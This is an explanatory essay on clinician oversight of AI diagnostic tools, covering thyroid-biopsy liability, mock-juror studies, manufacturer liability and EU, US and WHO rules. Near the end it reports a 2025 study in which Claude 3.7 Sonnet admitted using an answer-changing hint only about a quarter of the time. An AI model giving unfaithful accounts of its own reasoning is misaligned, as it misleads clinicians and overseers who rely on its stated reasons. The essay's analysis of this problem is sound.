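| Overrule the warning | The patient avoids a biopsy | The diagnosis is late, and the patient may sue |

Unnecessary tests can do considerable harm. In South Korea, where many healthy adults had thyroid scans, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from it stayed level. Most of these patients had surgery, and many must take hormones for life. But few people sue over the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have hurt them, because nobody can tell which patients had one.

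The threat of a lawsuit can therefore push the doctor towards a biopsy that isn't in the patient's interest. The treatment threshold from the chest pain case shows by how much. Let *H* be the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, *B* the benefit of finding a cancer, and *L* the cost to the doctor of having overruled a correct warning:

threshold for the patient = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

threshold for the doctor = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B* + *L*)

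Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 1, *B* is 9 and *L* is 40. The patient should have a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 10%, but a doctor worried about a lawsuit will want one if it is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, the patient is better off without a biopsy but will probably get one.

The endocrinologist's position depends a good deal on what the tool shows. American radiologists score thyroid nodules with a points system, TI-RADS. A simple cyst gets no points, while tiny bright spots add three because they may be calcium deposits, which suggest cancer. Crystals in the fluid of a harmless cyst can also show up as bright spots, usually with a tail behind them. If the tool marks the spots it counted as calcium, the endocrinologist can look again for the tail. If it gives only a score, the endocrinologist has nothing to check and has to choose between two opinions.

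### Whether review protects the patient or the manufacturer

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. A company can release a system with known weaknesses and rely on the clinician to catch its errors. This works only if busy clinicians can reliably detect those errors while caring for patients, and reviewers miss many of them. If an endocrinologist misses a cancer that the tool had flagged, or approves a biopsy that goes wrong, the endocrinologist is held responsible.

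The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the blame in public discussion fell on the pilots, though the automation had helped create the situation they failed to handle.

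*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* quotes a British doctor who signs the treatment orders but asks "how much of that blame falls on the developers" when the AI's advice is wrong. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues say in *The Lancet* that human oversight is largely symbolic because time pressure and automation bias turn it into cursory approval.

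Defenders of review rightly reply that these are arguments against doing it badly. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues that sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. In the thyroid case, that could mean a longer appointment, published error rates for cysts and a colleague who can give a second opinion. Meeting these conditions costs money, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time may not want to pay.

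Doctors already answer for results they did not produce. Some physicians interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* compared an AI reading of a heart tracing to a laboratory result, which a physician has to verify. The comparison is fair, but it does not place all the responsibility on the physician. When a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, it is at fault, and nobody expects the doctor to have rerun the test.

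Another reason to keep the clinician responsible is that patients can find their doctor. A software company may be abroad, out of business or protected by a contract, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that device manufacturers often disclaim liability. Many clinicians accept this responsibility. When an interpretation is wrong, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI", said a radiology user quoted in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found thirteen papers that leave responsibility with the clinician, but also two that observed vendors and developers gaining influence over the decisions. Being easy to find is a reason for the doctor to be the patient's first contact, but it doesn't follow that the doctor should pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

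The remaining argument for holding clinicians responsible is that it makes them more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw the opinion of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could then revise their diagnosis. One group read beforehand that they bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group got reminders of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, and a control group got no instructions about responsibility.

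| What physicians learned about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| They bear all of it | 59.6% |
| They share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder when they disagree with the AI | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made practically no difference. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), while the drop with shared responsibility could be due to chance. The result needs repeating, because the groups were small and the physicians faced no risk of a lawsuit in an online exercise. Liu and Wu also describe simple randomisation, which would rarely put exactly 24 physicians in each of four groups. Still, a hospital could add such a reminder to its software cheaply.

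### Malpractice and product liability

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. The United States and Germany both apply this test, but different people judge the breach, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. American jurors hear experts hired by each side and decide whose account of reasonable practice is more convincing. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the question.

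If the thyroid nodule turned out to be cancer, the patient would have to show that a reasonable endocrinologist would not have overruled the AI's warning, and that the delay did harm. Harm is difficult to prove because many thyroid cancers grow very slowly. Careful doctors don't biopsy every cyst, so a note of the features that made the nodule look harmless would be a strong defence. A doctor who biopsies an obvious cyst only because the AI flagged it, and injures the patient, must still justify the biopsy on medical grounds.

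The patient could also sue the manufacturer, arguing that the tool's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. American law makes this hard. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Patients may also need to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires access to the company's data. And the "learned intermediary" doctrine usually lets a device maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Having a clinician in the loop therefore helps the manufacturer defend itself, much as Elish would predict.

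Patients in the European Union will find it easier to sue over newer products. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

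Courts have decided very little about AI diagnosis. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University searched American cases for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that most of the relevant disputes involved ordinary software. In one, *Lowe v. Cerner*, a man suffered brain damage after gallbladder surgery when staff did not monitor his oxygen continuously. The lawsuit blamed the layout of the program in which the surgeon had entered the monitoring order. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned a ruling for the software company and allowed the case to continue, so a doctor's part in a decision does not always shield the manufacturer. But the case concerned an order form, and a court may treat a disputed medical opinion differently.

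### Experiments with mock jurors

Courts have issued few judgments, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment, with about 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about a drug dose. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

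Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts that German courts appoint.

| Average rating | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
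| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians judging an accepted unusual dose. On a seven-point scale this must be a misprint for 6.07, which also fits the reported differences between groups.)

In all four groups, the doctor seemed more reasonable when accepting advice to give standard care than when rejecting it. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they ignored AI advice to depart from standard care. Yet the doctor got little or no protection from rejecting the unusual dose and giving the standard treatment.

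The benefit of the AI's support is clearest when comparing doctors who gave the same treatment. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the unusual dose. By 2023, both differences had fallen to 0.42. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the two surveys recruited participants differently and excluded many of them for failing attention or comprehension checks.

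These experiments concerned a treatment. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied missed diagnoses, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. For the brain bleed, the results were:

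| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but people judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had given a correct warning. Bernstein thinks many of them regard AI as close to infallible. They also judged the radiologist in hindsight. A radiologist who overrules an alarm for a rare condition is usually right, but a jury sees only the case where the radiologist was wrong.

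Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by the same research group, describes an experiment in which 282 people considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI's result, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

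A second reading therefore protects the radiologist even when it does not help the patient, since the patient in the experiment suffered the same brain damage either way. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein accepted that reading twice takes longer and left it to each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk. A hospital that adopts double reading to reduce legal risk loses some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

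All these participants read a short text and gave their opinions alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts, look at the evidence and argue with each other, and most claims settle before a trial. The experiments are better evidence about what doctors have reason to fear than about what courts will do. For the endocrinologist, they suggest that overruling the AI is legally riskier than having no AI.

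### Manufacturers that accept liability

Some manufacturers have accepted liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye test cleared in 2018, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for its system's diagnoses. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, has also taken out malpractice insurance for its AI. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis because they are best placed to manage it.

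A manufacturer's promise covers the system's errors when clinics use it as directed. The clinic would still answer for testing a patient whom the instructions exclude, or for failing to refer someone with a positive result. This division fairly closely matches what each party controls, since the manufacturer controls the software and the clinic decides whom to test.

The cost could be affordable. If 10% of patients have the disease, the eye test misses 128 sick people in every 10,000 examined. If one in 1,000 of those missed patients won $500,000, the average cost would be $6.40 per examination, which a manufacturer could include in the price. One successful claim for every 100 missed patients would raise it to $64. An insurer can estimate these figures for a test that looks for one disease and has a known error rate. But for an LLM that answers any medical question, nobody knows the error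 rates well enough to set a premium with much confidence.

### What the rules require

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but the rules themselves are less uniform.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the risk and the system's level of autonomy. The article does not require anyone to approve each diagnosis, although it does require case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people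 must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also leaves much of the problem in the thyroid case unsolved. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on manufacturers and does not adequately address the setting where people use the system. Manufacturers can warn doctors about over-reliance but have no control over how long appointments last.

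Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because European device law already requires an outside body to assess them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

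Even these duties may change before they take effect. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing device law protects patients well enough to replace parts of the AI Act (Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). In December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements but insisted on human oversight rules for health institutions that use high-risk devices (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The German association of technical inspection bodies, whose members assess such devices, had warned in September against removing them from the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)).

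In the United States, clinician review helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, a program that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
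4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency now tolerates programs that give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the fourth condition remains. To meet it, a developer should tell clinicians what data the program used, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The thyroid tool fails the first condition because it analyses an ultrasound image, so it is a device however well its developer explains it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition.

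Software that fails a condition for exemption can still be sold if its developer meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which is how autonomous retinal systems reached the market without a clinician reviewing each case. American law in effect accepts a clinician's check in place of the regulator's, so the patient may have neither if the clinician cannot really review the software's recommendation.

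Some American states directly regulate the clinician's role when AI is used. Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives busy clinics a reason to have a provider glance at each message, since it does not depend on how carefully the provider reads. Illinois bans AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it suggests.

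WHO's guidance is advice to governments and companies and is not legally binding. In its 2021 report on AI ethics, WHO holds that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. In later guidance on large models, it discusses ways to compensate injured patients, including funds that pay without proof of fault. Such a fund could pay the woman who lost part of her sight without her first having to show that somebody had been careless.

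### Whether an LLM's explanation is enough

A clinician who must interpret an LLM's output, or review its basis, can ask the LLM to explain its answer. Whether the explanation lets the clinician meet that duty depends on what the clinician can check.

Suppose an LLM reads the thyroid scan report and recommends a biopsy, citing a solid nodule, tiny calcium deposits and a guideline. The endocrinologist can check the first two reasons against the image in less than a minute. If the nodule is full of fluid, the recommendation no longer holds. Checking whether the guideline applies takes longer, and the dermatology study of CORA found that physicians often accepted citations that only seemed to support an answer.

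An explanation is less useful for finding omissions, the most common severe errors in the NOHARM study. If the LLM overlooked an earlier biopsy that found the nodule harmless, its explanation will not mention the biopsy, so the endocrinologist has to search the record independently.

The explanation may not even describe how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's models, the model reported using the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may describe their reasoning more accurately, but a clinician cannot tell from a single explanation whether the model has done so.

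This matters less if the stated reasons are good enough on their own. A doctor who can confirm that a nodule is solid, has irregular edges and contains calcium has grounds for a biopsy, whatever happened inside the model. But the doctor also needs to know how often the system is wrong about such nodules, and an LLM's explanation of one case cannot provide that figure. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* similarly says that giving a clinician the final say is not enough without information about the model's uncertainty and its performance in different groups of patients.

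An LLM's explanation can satisfy the duty when it points to findings the clinician can see and knows how to interpret, as an endocrinologist can with a thyroid nodule. A family doctor who reads a persuasive argument for a disease they have never heard of can confirm that the patient has the listed symptoms, but can't confirm that those symptoms point to that disease. The doctor could still order a confirmatory test or refer the patient to a specialist who could review the reasoning properly.
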